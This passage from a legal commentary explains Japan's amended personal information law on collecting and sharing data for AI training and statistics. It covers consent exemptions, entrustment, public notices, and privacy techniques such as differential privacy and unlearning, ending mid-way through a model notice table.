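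Watanabe groups the methods by the stage at which a company would use them, and expects combinations of them to be the main measures against restoration.

| Stage | Methods | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Before sharing | Deletion, pseudonymisation, anonymisation | Names and clues buried in free text |
| In training | Differential privacy, secure computation, federated learning | Depends on the method |
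| At output | Filters that detect and block personal details | Whatever the parameters still contain |
| Afterwards | Unlearning, tests for re-identification | No proof that the information is gone |

*Secure computation* keeps data encrypted while a computer works on them, so the people running the analysis never see the originals. Takao Takenouchi (竹之内隆夫, 2025) gives an example in *PETs(Privacy Enhancing Technologies)のご紹介*, slides that the Privacy Tech Association, a trade group, presented to a forum of Japan's financial regulator. One company holds people's financial records and another holds their purchase records. The companies use secure computation to match the two sets by name and train a model on the result, without either seeing the other's records. The model might predict that people with assets above a certain level tend to buy a certain product. The association suggested this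 use for the exemption while the Commission was still preparing the bill.

In *federated learning*, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' data and sends only the changes in the parameters to a central computer, which combines them. A leak from the central computer would expose far less than a leak of the original files.

Both methods reduce the danger during processing, when a recipient would otherwise hold raw records, but they do not limit what the finished model memorises. The two companies' joint model could retain an unusual customer's purchases even if nobody saw them during training. A company could therefore have excellent security and still produce a model that fails the non-identifiability condition.

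Synthetic data pose a similar problem. A company trains a model on real records to generate invented ones with the same overall statistics, and others work with the invented records. But the model may reproduce a real record by accident.

Output filters are easy to add and can stop a chatbot from printing a home address. But once a developer publishes the model's parameters, users can run the model without the filter. An open model would therefore need stronger protection during training than a closed one to be equally safe.

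### What differential privacy guarantees

Among the methods in the table, differential privacy comes closest to a mathematical version of the condition that no link to a person remains. It limits how much the result of training can depend on any one record. In the usual method, the training program caps each example's influence on the model, then adds random noise to obscure the influence that remains.

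The guarantee has two parameters, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). If two training sets differ in one record, the probability of any outcome that an attacker might look for in the finished model is at most *e*^ε times as high with the record as without it, plus δ, where *e* is about 2.718. A smaller ε gives stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. When both are zero, the record does not affect the probability of any outcome.

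A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let the outcome be that the attacker declares a record to have been in the training data. The true positive rate is how often the attacker declares this about records that were in it, and the false positive rate is how often the attacker does so about records that were not. Therefore:

true positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false positive rate + δ

If ε = 1, δ is negligible and the false positive rate is 1%, the true positive rate can be at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%. Suppose 10,000 patients were in the data and 10,000 comparable people were not. An attacker who wrongly picked out 100 of the outsiders could correctly pick out at most about 272 of the patients. This bound holds for every attacker, including one using methods not yet invented, and cannot be established by testing a finished model.

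The guarantee still allows some link. Of the 372 people picked out in this example, up to 272 could be actual patients, so each would have up to a 73% chance of being one, compared with 50% before the attack. The APPI has no equivalent of ε, and the Commission has not yet indicated how small the remaining difference must be.

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters trained in this way. Its ε is at most 2 and its δ is about one in ten billion. These values limit the true positive rate to about 7.4% at a false positive rate of 1%. When Google's researchers gave the model the openings of texts from its training data, they detected no sign that it had memorised the continuations.

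The privacy protection reduced the model's quality, and Takenouchi puts its accuracy at about the level of models from five years earlier. The Privacy Tech Association represents companies with an interest in selling privacy technology, so its acknowledgment of this drawback makes the figure somewhat more credible. Methods that blur data lose information by design, as the same slides explain, while methods that conceal data tend to be slower or allow fewer kinds of analysis.

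VaultGemma's guarantee also applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a person. If details about someone appear in two sequences, the simplest version of the bound doubles ε to 4, and the ceiling at a 1% false positive rate rises from 7.4% to about 55%. With three sequences, the bound no longer limits an attack's success, although an actual attack might succeed much less often. A regular customer's purchases over ten years could easily fill several sequences. The guarantee for a drugstore model would need to cover each customer's whole history as one unit, which would require more noise and probably reduce accuracy further.

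### When a link survives

A developer who finds a person's details in a finished model has few good options. Retraining from scratch without the record removes its influence, but this is very expensive for a large model, and Borkar and colleagues' results suggest that it may expose someone else's details. *Unlearning* is an attempt to get the same effect by adjusting the existing parameters.

The government's statement that nobody can generally prove erasure is consistent with research on unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested various unlearning methods, which are meant to remove specific knowledge from a model. With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, an average of 21% of the target knowledge remained. Compressing the models by storing each parameter less precisely, a routine step that makes them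 cheaper to run, raised that average to 83%. The methods had hidden much of the knowledge rather than removing it, so a developer who tested only the uncompressed models would have overestimated how much had been erased.

This gives the government a practical reason not to treat every surviving link as a violation. If developers had to prove that no trace of anyone remained, none could safely use the exemption for a large model. But the government's answer fits poorly with Article 2(13) of the Act, which requires a product that is not information about an individual. That requirement concerns the result, and excusing a developer who took reasonable measures partly shifts the test to the developer's effort.

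The Commission might reconcile the two by treating a model as general if ordinary users could not get personal details out of it, and by penalizing only developers who neglected known precautions. The secretariat's draft of 1 October 2026 points in this direction. It includes preventing restoration among its four data-management arrangements, but proposes no maximum rate of successful extraction or value for ε. Watanabe says the government plans to give examples of technical methods in the guidelines and to use checklists. He advises developers to start testing models for identification and inference before those appear, and to keep records of the results.

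Whether a measure counts as reasonable will probably depend on its cost and how much it weakens the model. Most developers can afford to remove duplicates from the training data, delete obvious identifiers and test the finished model for memorised records, so the Commission could expect these steps of nearly everyone. It would find it harder to insist on differential privacy for a general language model while the technique sets performance back by several years. The balance could be different for a smaller model trained on medical histories, because memorisation is more likely, a leak would do more harm, and the model may need to do only one task well. Both Diet committees asked the government to consider incentives for privacy-enhancing technologies, but neither asked for a mandatory standard. The upper house committee also asked the government to study these technologies and promote their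 use.

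## Collecting public sensitive information without consent

Article 30-2(1) concerns the collection of data, such as when a developer copies web pages before training a language model on them. It allows a business to acquire sensitive information without consent if the information is currently public, the business needs it for statistics creation or for passing it on under the sharing exemption, and the business has already published its name and plans. Paragraphs (2) to (4) limit what the business may do while it keeps the information. According to Rijo, a diagram in the secretariat's October draft shows web scraping (automated copying of web pages) and similar methods as the source.

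### The exceptions that already exist

Any business can already collect some public sensitive information without consent. The version of Article 20(2) now in force has eight exceptions to the consent requirement. The first six cover legal requirements, the protection of life, health or property, public health and children's development, help for public bodies, and academic research. The seventh covers information made public by the person concerned, or by a public body, an academic research institution, a news organisation, a professional writer, a religious or political organisation, or a foreign counterpart of one of these. The eighth covers cases added by Cabinet order, namely facts that are obvious from seeing or photographing someone, and data that a business receives through entrustment, a merger or joint use.

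Under the seventh exception, a business may copy a diagnosis from a woman's own blog about her breast cancer, but not from her cousin's blog unless the cousin is a professional writer. The exception applies regardless of purpose, so an insurer that copied the diagnosis from the woman's blog would not breach Article 20(2), although other rules would limit what it could do with the information.

To show why the old law troubled AI developers, Watanabe and colleagues list patients' blogs, religious beliefs posted on social media, news reports of crimes, and disability information on a support group's website. These examples somewhat overstate the gap in the old law, since people usually publish the first two themselves and the press publishes the third. The bigger difficulty is that a developer cannot establish who wrote each of the billions of pages its crawler (the program that copies them)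 may collect, and whether the writer is the person described. The collection exemption removes the need to do so.

The amendment also loosens the exceptions for protecting life, health or property and for public health and children. These will apply where a business has reasonable grounds for not obtaining consent, even if it could have asked. A new exception covers acquisitions that are clearly not against the person's will, such as a hotel receiving a guest's details from a booking site. Watanabe's slides *令和8年改正個人情報保護法* (渡邉, 2026) list AI training among the uses that go beyond what a customer would reasonably expect and therefore fall outside this new exception.

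### What the Commission told OpenAI

The Commission sent its notice to OpenAI on 1 June 2023 and published a summary, *OpenAI に対する注意喚起の概要* (2023), the next day. It acted under Article 147, which allows it to give guidance and advice. This was the first administrative guidance to a generative AI platform, according to the Policy Research Institute's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023). The summary contains no finding that OpenAI had broken the law.

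The Commission told OpenAI not to acquire sensitive information about anyone, whether or not they used ChatGPT, without prior consent unless an exception in Article 20(2) applied. It also set out four steps for collecting training data. First, OpenAI should try to keep sensitive information out of the data it collected. Second, it should reduce any that was included as soon as possible after collection. Third, if it still found some, it should delete it or make the people unidentifiable as soon as possible and before turning the data into a training dataset. Fourth, if a person or the Commission asked it to stop collecting sensitive information from a particular site or third party, it should comply unless it had a legitimate reason to refuse.

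Under the notice, OpenAI was also not to handle sensitive information that users had typed into ChatGPT after opting out of training, unless it had a legitimate reason. It had to explain in Japanese, to both users and non-users, what it used their personal information for.

The four steps fit awkwardly with Article 20(2) because a developer cannot filter a page until it has copied it. By the second step, it may already have acquired sensitive information unlawfully. The Commission seems to have been willing to tolerate accidental collection if the company quickly cleaned up the data. This was workable, but it left developers dependent on the regulator's restraint. They also had to delete the cousin's post from the data, or remove its link to the woman, before training began.

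### Who may collect, and for what

Any business that handles personal information can use Article 30-2(1). In the APPI, this includes non-profit bodies and self-employed people who use a database of such information in their work. Public bodies follow a separate chapter, which lets them hold personal information only as far as their legal duties require. Foreign companies can also come under the Act, as the notice to OpenAI shows, but the exemption only lifts a restriction in Japanese law. According to Watanabe and colleagues, a global developer must separately examine how the exemption applies to data on foreign servers and how it fits with other countries' privacy laws.

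As under the sharing exemption, every purpose of handling must be permitted. Suppose a company uses the same crawl for a search engine and a language model. Pre-training the model can count as statistics creation, but building a search index that leads users to pages about named people does not. The exemption therefore would not cover the sensitive information in that crawl. The company would probably need to crawl separately for the model, or find another legal basis for the index.

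The other permitted purpose is sharing, so a data company may crawl the web to supply a model developer if it meets the conditions of the sharing exemption. The developer cannot then use that exemption to pass the information to anyone else.

The business must also *need* to handle the sensitive information. Watanabe and colleagues take this to mean that the exemption does not permit businesses to seek out such information. They recommend that developers filter out what they can and rely on the exemption for the rest. This is sensible advice for training a general language model, which requires a great deal of text but does not particularly require the fact that a named woman has cancer. But it seems too strict a reading of the provision for some projects. A health researcher studying how people with depression describe their symptoms online has to look for posts by people with depression,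 so the need for sensitive information is much clearer than in general pre-training.

Images make filtering harder. The same lawyers mention photographs that show a disability, people taking part in a religious ceremony, or faces that accompany crime reports. The Cabinet order's exception for visible facts covers a business that sees or photographs the person, but it does not obviously cover one that downloads a photograph someone else took. Developers of image models may therefore rely on the new exemption more than developers of text models.

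### What "currently public" means

The test applies when a business acquires the information. According to Watanabe, information on a person's public profile, in a newspaper article or in a published interview passes. Information from a closed database fails even if the same facts are public elsewhere, because the business didn't get them from a public source. The exemption goes further than Article 20(2) mainly because, unlike that article, it has no list of approved publishers. The table shows how the two rules treat five things a crawler might copy, assuming the developer meets the exemption's other conditions.

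| Item | Existing exception for public material | Collection exemption |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis on the patient's own public profile | Applies | Applies |
| A conviction in a news report | Applies | Applies |
| The same diagnosis in a cousin's public post | Does not apply | Applies, on the wording |
| The same diagnosis in a closed database | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| A stolen patient file that someone has reposted publicly | Does not apply | Uncertain |

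The new rule makes the most difference for the cousin's post, which is also the hardest case to defend. The older exception is justified by the patient's own choice to publish, or by publication by an institution that usually has some duty or public reason to do so. Neither justification applies when a relative indiscreetly reveals the information. The new rule therefore depends on the Commission's argument that the risk is low, which holds here only if the developer keeps the copy secure and the model does not memorise it.

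Anyone can open the stolen file, so it is public in the ordinary sense, and the test as Watanabe describes it does not require the original publication to have been lawful. But Article 30-2(1) sets aside only Article 20(2). Article 20(1), which forbids acquiring personal information by deception or other improper means, still applies, and breaching it can lead to a surcharge under the amended Act. The Commission's general guidelines on the APPI give a similar example, in which a business acquires personal information although it knows, or could easily know, that someone else obtained it improperly.

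Those guidelines predate the exemption, but under them a developer that downloads files from a site known for stolen data is fairly clearly acquiring them unlawfully. They are less clear about a crawler that picks up one stolen table among billions of ordinary pages. The developer does not know where the table came from and perhaps could not easily have found out, so the acquisition may well be lawful. Its position would be much weaker if it then discovered the table and kept it, especially if it crawled the same site again.

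How a business accesses the information also matters. Discussing scraping under a related rule on contact details, Watanabe advises particular care where a business gets round access controls, automatically copies pages in breach of a site's terms, or registers under a false identity. Breaching a site's terms does not necessarily make an acquisition improper under Article 20(1). Breaking through a login is more serious, and the amended Act also criminalises some acquisitions by deception or interference with the holder's control.

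Pages with restricted access probably fall outside the exemption even if the crawler gains access without deception, according to Watanabe and colleagues. A post visible only to approved followers is a clear example. A forum that admits anyone who registers is harder to classify, because the login keeps out crawlers but hardly any people.

The same lawyers think the exemption probably also excludes information deleted before the developer collects it, such as an old post obtained from the site's private backup. But deleted pages often survive in public archives, and many developers download ready-made collections of web pages instead of crawling the web themselves. Suppose the patient deleted her profile in March and a developer downloaded a public archive containing it in June. The diagnosis was still public in June, though no longer where she had posted it, so the test, read literally,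 is met. The patient might reasonably object that her deletion should matter, and the Commission could say so in its guidelines.

The test applies at the time of acquisition, so the developer's copy does not become unlawful if the original is later deleted. The developer may continue to use the copy within the limits that apply to everything it collected under the exemption.

### What the business may do afterwards

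Paragraph (2) requires the business to keep its notice public for as long as it handles the information, and paragraph (3) requires it to publish most changes before it makes them. Paragraph (4) bars the business from handling the information beyond what it needs for the statistics creation or sharing announced in the notice.

Paragraph (4) is stricter than the ordinary rule, which allows reasonably related new purposes. According to Watanabe, it rules out using the data for sales approaches to individuals, individual scoring, staff assessment and hiring decisions. A research department also cannot let the sales department of the same company use the data for a purpose outside the notice. Watanabe and colleagues therefore expect developers to label data collected under the exemption, store them apart from other data and record who uses them.

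The limits also cover copies and processed versions, as long as these are still information about a living individual. A table of symptoms by age group is exempt because it doesn't describe any identifiable person, but a model that can still output the woman's diagnosis may be covered. If the Commission treated the memorised diagnosis as a processed copy, paragraph (4) could restrict what the developer does with the model, including uses unrelated to the training data.

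A developer might avoid these limits for part of its data by relying on the older exception. The diagnosis on the patient's own profile qualifies under both rules, and the limits in paragraph (4) apply only to information acquired under Article 30-2(1). But the developer would have to prove that the patient wrote the profile, which again requires sorting the data. Most developers will probably find it easier to apply the stricter limits to the whole crawl.

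It is less clear how far a business can extend its plans by changing the notice. Suppose a developer collects the cousin's post for one model, the cousin deletes it, and the developer then wants to use its copy for a very different model. Paragraph (3) allows changes if the developer publishes them first. But if the second model counts as a new project that requires a fresh acquisition under paragraph (1), the developer can't acquire the post under that paragraph because it is no longer public. The lawyers' view that a substantially different model needs "a new notice or another legal basis" doesn't settle which paragraph applies.

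### What remains of the 2023 notice

Once the exemption takes effect, a developer that meets its conditions will have a legal basis for acquiring the cousin's post and training on it. But Watanabe expects all four steps in the notice to OpenAI to remain as practical guidance.

Keeping out unneeded sensitive information fits the requirement that the information be necessary, and it reduces the risk of memorisation. But if developers had to delete or de-identify all the sensitive information they found before training, as in the third step, the exemption would cover little more than the time between copying a page and cleaning it. The Commission could keep that step for stolen material, and for names and other details the work does not need, without defeating the purpose of the new rule.

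The fourth step lets people ask a developer to exclude a particular site from collection, which paragraphs (1) to (4) do not. Watanabe and colleagues argue that developers should still honour such requests, because the exemption covers only information they need to handle. The argument is reasonable, but a developer could answer that it needs broad coverage of the web and cannot make exceptions for everyone who asks. Unless the Commission keeps the fourth step in its new guidelines, the woman's safest course would be to persuade her cousin to take the post down before a crawler reaches it.

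## Sharing personal data with another organisation without consent

The sharing exemption in Article 30-2(5) is much broader than the collection exemption because it also covers information that was never public. A company can use it to pass on purchase histories or prescription records that nobody outside the company has seen. On 12 May 2026, a member of the lower house committee asked whether the exemption covered unpublished medical histories with patients' names on them. According to Watanabe, the government said yes, provided the recipient used them only for statistics creation. The recipient could be the state, a local government, a company or a sole trader.

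Suppose a supermarket chain, a drugstore chain and a card company want to give customer records to an AI developer. The developer plans to train a model to predict how spending in a district shifts between shops and types of goods when prices rise. The retailers know what each member bought from them. The card company knows how much each cardholder paid at every shop, but not what they bought.

The three companies cannot avoid the consent rule by deleting the names. In *統計データ作成サービスと個人情報保護法* (2026), a newsletter on services that turn several companies' data into statistics, Watanabe explains that the test is whether the provider can identify the person, not whether the recipient can. If the supermarket can match a nameless row to its own member database, handing over the row counts as providing personal data, even if the developer could never tell whose it is. Asking millions of customers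 for consent is hardly practical, and it could distort the results because the people who agree may shop differently from those who do not.

### Conditions for the transfer

Paragraph (5) sets aside the consent rule and the rule that limits a business to the purposes it has specified. The supermarket can therefore share addresses that it collected only to make deliveries. Under a footnote in the secretariat's October draft, the recipient may also acquire sensitive information this way without consent, so the drugstore chain can include prescriptions. Rijo notes that the draft also applies the exemption to personal information outside a searchable database, such as a box of paper forms.

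The recipient must be a business that handles personal information, or a public body, and must handle the records only for statistics creation. Both sides must publish their names and a description of the work before the transfer.

Each provider also needs a written or electronic agreement with the developer. The Act requires the agreement to state clearly that the transfer takes place under Article 30-2(5), which makes the parties choose their legal basis at the outset. Without this requirement, a company could treat a transfer as entrustment and claim the exemption only after the Commission started asking questions. A confidentiality contract that does not cite Article 30-2(5) would not be enough, and the transfer could then breach the consent rule.

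The October draft describes the agreement as one stating that the provider is sharing the data solely for statistics creation. It also calls it "desirable" for the parties to confirm and record:

- what statistics or model the recipient intends to make;
- which data items it needs for that;
- what arrangements it has for handling the data properly.

These points are described as "desirable", so they are not legally required. A careful provider will still want them in writing, because it can hardly judge what the developer needs without a list of data items, and it may face a surcharge if it simply believes a dishonest recipient. Watanabe would add clauses on security, reuse and onward transfer. He also advises the parties to agree on the wording of their public notices in advance, because the two notices have to match.

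### Names and other details the work does not need

Opposition members repeatedly asked the government to require providers to remove names and addresses from medical histories before sharing them. The minister in charge replied that this was easy for structured data, such as a table with a column for names, but that much of the data was unstructured and a uniform duty would place a heavy burden on providers such as hospitals. The Act therefore contains no general requirement to pseudonymise data before sharing it.

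The exemption does require the recipient to need the information to create statistics. According to Watanabe's account of the debates, the government's view is that a provider fails this condition and acts unlawfully if it hands over names that are plainly unnecessary for the work and easy to remove.

To train the model that forecasts district spending, the developer needs each customer's district and age band, and the dates, prices and items of their purchases. The supermarket keeps names and telephone numbers in separate columns that it can delete in minutes, so it must delete them. The drugstore chain also has pharmacists' notes, where the names of patients and relatives appear mid-sentence and no program would reliably find them all. But the forecasting model does not need the notes, and the chain can easily leave out the whole column. The government's concession on unstructured data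 should help only when the text itself is useful, for instance to train a model to summarise pharmacists' notes.

A diagram in the October draft rules out providing data that carry a high risk of harm, are unnecessary for the work and are not technically difficult to delete. The government's answers in the Diet did not include the high-risk condition, which could narrow the duty to delete. If the Commission judged the risk by the whole record, the drugstore chain would clearly have to delete names, because a name next to a prescription reveals an illness. But the supermarket might argue that it could leave names in, because a name next to a list of vegetables reveals little. That would be an odd result when deletion takes almost no effort, and the final guidelines could prevent it by treating names as high-risk in any customer file.

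The developer also has a duty to reduce the data. The government plans to require recipients, through Commission rules, to have measures for deleting unneeded items as the work proceeds. If trial runs show that age bands do not improve the forecasts, the developer should delete them rather than keep them in case they become useful.

### What the developer may do with the records

Under paragraph (6), the developer must keep its notice public as long as it handles the records or any copy or processed version of them. Under paragraph (9), it may only use them as far as the announced statistics creation requires. A business that breaks this limit may face an order or a surcharge.

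Paragraphs (7) and (8) cover changes to the notice. The developer can update its own name after the name has changed, but it can change the substance of the work only if both it and the provider publish the change beforehand. A developer that collected its data from the web can change its plans alone, whereas the supermarket can stop the developer from using its records to forecast housing demand by declining to publish the change. With three providers, the developer needs all three to publish the change or must leave out the records of any that refuse.

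Paragraph (14) applies the Act's duties on security and supervision of staff and contractors. Those duties ordinarily cover personal data, so the paragraph seems to matter most for material outside a database, such as a folder of scanned receipts. Article 19's ban on improper use also applies. Under Article 35, customers can also ask a company to stop using or sharing their data in certain cases, such as unlawful handling.

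What the developer may do with its trained model depends on the non-identifiability condition. If the model keeps no link to any customer, these limits do not apply to it, and the developer may sell it to anyone, including the supermarket's competitors. But releasing a model that can still reproduce a customer's prescriptions could be a forbidden transfer of the drugstore chain's data.

### Why the records may go no further

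The proviso to paragraph (5) bars a recipient from using the exemption to pass on data it received that way. Paragraph (10) also forbids the recipient to give the personal data to a third party by most other routes, including the opt-out scheme. *Navigating Japan's proposed APPI amendments* describes these bans on reuse and further provision as "strict". The bans have exceptions for transfers that the law requires and for similar cases. A business that collected public sensitive information may also share it once under paragraph (5), if it announced that purpose. Watanabe does not list the customer's consent among the exceptions.

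If the card company asked the developer for a copy of the combined dataset, the developer would have to refuse, because the card company supplied only part of the data and is a third party to the retailers' records. The same would apply to a university that wanted the records for a study of household budgets. Either could ask the retailers instead, because the ban on chains of transfers does not stop an original holder from making a separate exempt transfer to each recipient.

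The exemption's other safeguards depend on the ban. The supermarket chose the developer, signed an agreement with it and named it in a public notice. If the developer could pass the records to a second company, and that company to a third, a customer who read the notice could not know who held her purchase history.

Paragraph (11) extends the ban on passing on personal data to information that is not personal data. Once names are deleted, the developer may be unable to tell whose purchases a coded row describes, so for the developer the row may be only personally referable information. Without paragraph (11), the developer could argue that the ban did not apply to its copy.

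The developer may still hire contractors, because the Act does not treat them as third parties. The October draft's diagram shows that the same bans on reuse and onward transfer apply to a contractor who labels or stores the records for the developer.

### Browsing logs and Article 31-3

A parallel provision, Article 31-3, covers personally referable information, such as browsing logs stored under a cookie ID. Suppose a recipe website wants to give its logs to the supermarket, which would use them to find out which recipes increase sales of which ingredients. The website does not know who its visitors are, but the supermarket can link many of the logs to named members because both companies use the same advertising ID.

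Under the existing Article 31, the website would have to confirm that those members had agreed, because it expects the supermarket to acquire the logs as personal data. Article 31-3 removes this requirement when the logs are shared to create statistics. In exchange, the supermarket has similar duties to the developer in the earlier example. It must keep its notice public, use the data only for the announced purpose, keep them secure and not pass them on.

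Watanabe says the provision aims to close a loophole through which information could circulate freely as long as nobody turned it into personal data. If the exemption's duties applied only when the *provider* could identify people, two companies could agree that the provider would send the logs without names and the recipient would add them afterwards. Article 31-3 therefore attaches the duties to what the recipient acquires. If the supermarket could not link the logs to its members and did not expect to, the website would need neither consent under Article 31 nor the new exemption.

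### Recipients and servers abroad

Under the existing Article 28, a company generally needs a person's consent to give their data to a third party in another country. It doesn't need this special consent if the Commission recognises that country's protection as equivalent to Japan's, or if the recipient has a system that meets the Commission's standards. The sharing exemption requires a foreign recipient to have such a system. If the AI developer were American, it would have to be able to protect the records as the APPI requires, as well as meet all the other conditions. Commission rules will set out what the system must include.

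After the transfer, paragraph (13) requires the providers to take the steps necessary to ensure that the foreign developer keeps up its protections, and to publish information about those steps. The existing rule, Article 28(3), requires a company to give such information only to people who ask for it. Publication suits the exemption better, because customers who were not asked for consent are unlikely to know about the transfer. According to the October draft, paragraph (12) also deals with transfers abroad. The ban in paragraph (10) stops a recipient in Japan from forwarding the records to another company overseas.

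A Japanese developer may also train its model on rented computers in another country. The government told the Diet that the exemption does not relax the existing rules on cross-border transfers in this situation. According to Watanabe, if a foreign government might gain access to the data, the developer must either inform the people concerned and obtain their consent, or have contracts and controls over its contractors that can manage the risk. Since the purpose of the exemption is to avoid asking for consent, most developers will presumably choose the contracts. But a contract seems unlikely to manage the risk if the other country's law compels the cloud company to hand over data. Encryption with keys kept in Japan would help protect stored data, but a computer ordinarily has to decrypt data to train on them.

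Some cloud companies fall outside the rules on both third parties and contractors. Under the Commission's published answers, this applies to a provider if its contract and its actual practice keep it from handling the personal data that customers store. A company that only rents out disk space can qualify, but one that prepares the data or runs the training for the developer probably cannot. In March 2024 the Commission issued a notice that cloud companies that do handle personal data come under the APPI.

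Opposition members in both houses asked about recipients with ties to foreign intelligence services and warned that Japan could become a "digital colony". The government pointed to the Act's security duties and to cooperation with other ministries and foreign authorities. It said it had no plans at this stage to restrict sharing with companies from countries that do not let Japanese companies receive similar data.

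A separate measure may address some of these concerns. Japan's government plans to amend its economic security law, according to a Kyodo News report relayed by the Thai news agency InfoQuest on 5 October 2026. Organisations with large amounts of data would have to notify the state before passing sensitive personal data to third parties. "Sensitive" is broader here than in the APPI and includes location data, fingerprints, genetic data and financial transactions as well as medical histories. The duty would probably apply to several hundred organisations, including banks and hospitals, and would also cover storing data with outside cloud companies and data centres. The government is also considering a system for deciding whether to allow a transfer.

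The government aims to submit the bill to the Diet in 2027, so its terms could change. If the Diet passes it in this form, the card company in the example might not need its customers' consent to share payment records, but it might still have to notify the state first.

### The same project under entrustment

The three companies could instead hire the developer as their contractor. They can do this now, whereas the exemption is not yet in effect. Watanabe predicts that it will take effect on 1 April 2028. Entrustment has no special conditions for sensitive information and requires neither the public notices nor the special agreement. However, Article 25 requires each company to supervise the developer, which means choosing a suitable contractor, signing a proper contract and keeping track of how it handles the data. The companies could share that work, but each would remain responsible for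 its own records.

| | Entrustment | Sharing exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the developer works for | Each client | Itself |
| Provider's duty to supervise the developer | Yes | No, though the Act binds the developer directly |
| Public notices by both sides | Not required | Required |
| Matching a customer's records across companies | Not allowed | Unsettled |
| Training the developer's own model | Not allowed | Allowed, if it is the announced statistics creation |

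Entrustment severely limits how a contractor can analyse the data. Under the Commission's published answers, a contractor may not match individuals across different clients' data, and mixing clients' records may also fall outside the entrusted work. The contractor may produce combined statistics without matching people, and Watanabe recommends tabulating each client's data separately and adding up only the totals.

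Suppose that when prices rise, the supermarket's food sales in one district fall from 100 million to 90 million yen a month, while the drugstore chain's rise from 20 million to 28 million. A contractor can report both figures but cannot tell whether the same households moved their shopping to the drugstores, or whether some households cut back while others bought more. To build a model that forecasts how shoppers respond to prices, the developer has to distinguish these cases by following the same customers across both chains.

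Whether the exemption allows matching is unsettled. The definition of statistics creation does not ban matching as a step towards a general result, but Watanabe doubts that it is allowed because he sees such work as aimed at individuals. If matching were forbidden, the three companies would gain much less from the exemption, since a contractor can already add up their totals. The Commission would therefore have good reason to allow matching as an intermediate step, perhaps on condition that the developer uses codes instead of names.

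The other major difference is who can keep the model. As a contractor, the developer may analyse the supermarket's records for the supermarket, but may not use them to train a model for its own business. The existing law enforces this limit mainly through the client's duty to supervise the contractor. According to the secretariat, some clients did not supervise properly, and contractors used data for their own purposes.

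The new Article 30-3 prohibits the contractor itself from handling the data beyond what is necessary for the entrusted work, except where a law requires it or in an emergency such as a disaster rescue. Watanabe's examples of violations include training a general-purpose model on client data, using one client's data for another client's model, improving the contractor's own product and searching the data for sales leads. The Commission will be able to act against the contractor directly, even if the client does not complain.

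Listing "improving our services" among the contractor's tasks may not be enough to make an arrangement entrustment. That depends on how the arrangement works in practice, and the contractor has to be assisting with the client's business, by methods the client decides. If the supermarket is willing to let the developer train its own model, it is safer to transfer the data separately under the exemption and meet its conditions.

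The amendment also relieves some contractors of most of their other duties under the Act. Article 58-2 applies to contractors that handle data mechanically, such as a company that types in paper forms exactly as the client instructs. The contract must specify every handling method and let the client see how the data is being handled, and the contractor must follow it. The contractor is still subject to Article 30-3 and the security duties. An AI developer that decides how to train a model is unlikely to qualify, as is an online chatbot service that uses its customers' conversations to improve its models.

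Companies that already send data to such services need to review their contracts before the amendment takes effect. For facial recognition and children's data, the Act treats certain earlier consents and notices as valid under the new rules, but it has no such provision for entrustment. A five-year cloud contract signed in 2025 that lets the provider train on its clients' data would therefore get no special protection when Article 30-3 comes into force. Watanabe advises starting with the longest contracts.

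## Publication in place of consent

A company that uses the new exemptions must publish who is using the data and for what purpose, but it does not have to tell each person. English summaries that use the word "notice" can blur this difference. The APPI treats publication and notification as separate duties, and the Commission's general guidelines describe publication as making something known to the public and notification as informing the person directly, for example by letter or email. A customer whose records go to an AI developer may therefore not learn of it unless she finds the announcement herself.

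Businesses already have to notify people of the purposes for which they collect personal information, or publish those purposes. Many do so with a broad line in a privacy policy, and under the guidelines a poster in a shop can count as publication. The new duty is a condition of the exemption, and it is more demanding because the announcement must name the organisations and describe the project.

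### What the Act requires

| | Collection exemption | Sharing exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | The business that collects | Provider and recipient |
| Names on the notice | Its own | Both parties' |
| Other contents | A description of the work, and any items that Commission rules add | The same |
| Deadline | Before collecting | Before the transfer |
| Duration | While the business handles the information | While the recipient handles the records |
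| Changes | Most changes in advance | The recipient's new name afterwards, changes to the work in advance and by both parties |

A developer that stores its training data, or copies of them, for ten years must keep the notice up for ten years. If it deletes the data after six months, it can apparently take the notice down then, even if it still sells the model. The continuing duty in paragraph (6) binds the recipient, so a customer who checks only the provider's website may find no notice there a year after the transfer.

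A company may use the data only for the work it has announced, so it has a reason to describe that work vaguely. An announcement of "AI development" would tell readers almost nothing and would permit almost any model that qualifies as statistics creation. The rules on what announcements must contain will have to counteract this incentive.

### What the October draft adds

Commission rules will specify what else must be published and how. Under the secretariat's October draft, the method should be highly transparent and easy to search. Rijo reports that the main proposal is to put each sharing arrangement on one web page that names both parties and that search engines can read.

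None of this is binding yet, and the secretariat's draft appears to be the latest version as of early December 2026.

The proposal would rule out some easy ways to comply technically without informing the public. For example, a company could publish a page but tell search engines to ignore it, making it very hard to find. It could also publish one general statement that it shares data with "partners" for several projects. If each arrangement had a separate, searchable page, a customer could search for her supermarket's name and see which developers had received its data.

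Some businesses asked for more freedom when the Commission consulted on the reform in 2025. According to the Commission's summary of the opinions, one respondent asked it to allow fairly general descriptions, because naming each recipient every time could discourage sharing. Another said companies testing an idea before launch might be unable to reveal their partners, and a third feared that advance publication would attract hostile press coverage of harmless projects. Watanabe and colleagues also report the objection that detailed notices could expose trade secrets and show criminals which companies to target.

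A small company with a new product has reason to worry about secrecy, but the Act requires the names of both parties to be published before the transfer, so Commission rules can hardly remove that requirement. The rules can limit how much technical detail a company must reveal. For example, a company can disclose in a notice that a developer holds recordings of telephone calls without saying where the developer stores them. Bad publicity is a weaker objection, since publication is meant to let people react.

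### A model page for a speech developer

Suppose an imaginary company, Aozora Speech, wants to train a model that turns spoken Japanese into text. Minato Mail Order, also imaginary, is a retailer with recordings of 400,000 customer service calls. Some callers mention illnesses when they order food supplements, so the recordings include sensitive information.

The page below follows the proposed format of one page for the arrangement. "Act" marks items the law requires. "Addition" marks items the Act does not list for the notice, although Commission rules could make them compulsory.

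| Item | Text on the page | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Minato Mail Order | Act |
| Recipient | Aozora Speech | Act |
| Work | Training a general model that turns Japanese speech into text, including regional accents. The model will not recognise individual speakers or imitate their voices. | Act |
| Data | Recordings of customer service calls from 2025 to 2027. We have removed account numbers and the separate name field. Callers may mention names or illnesses. | Addition |
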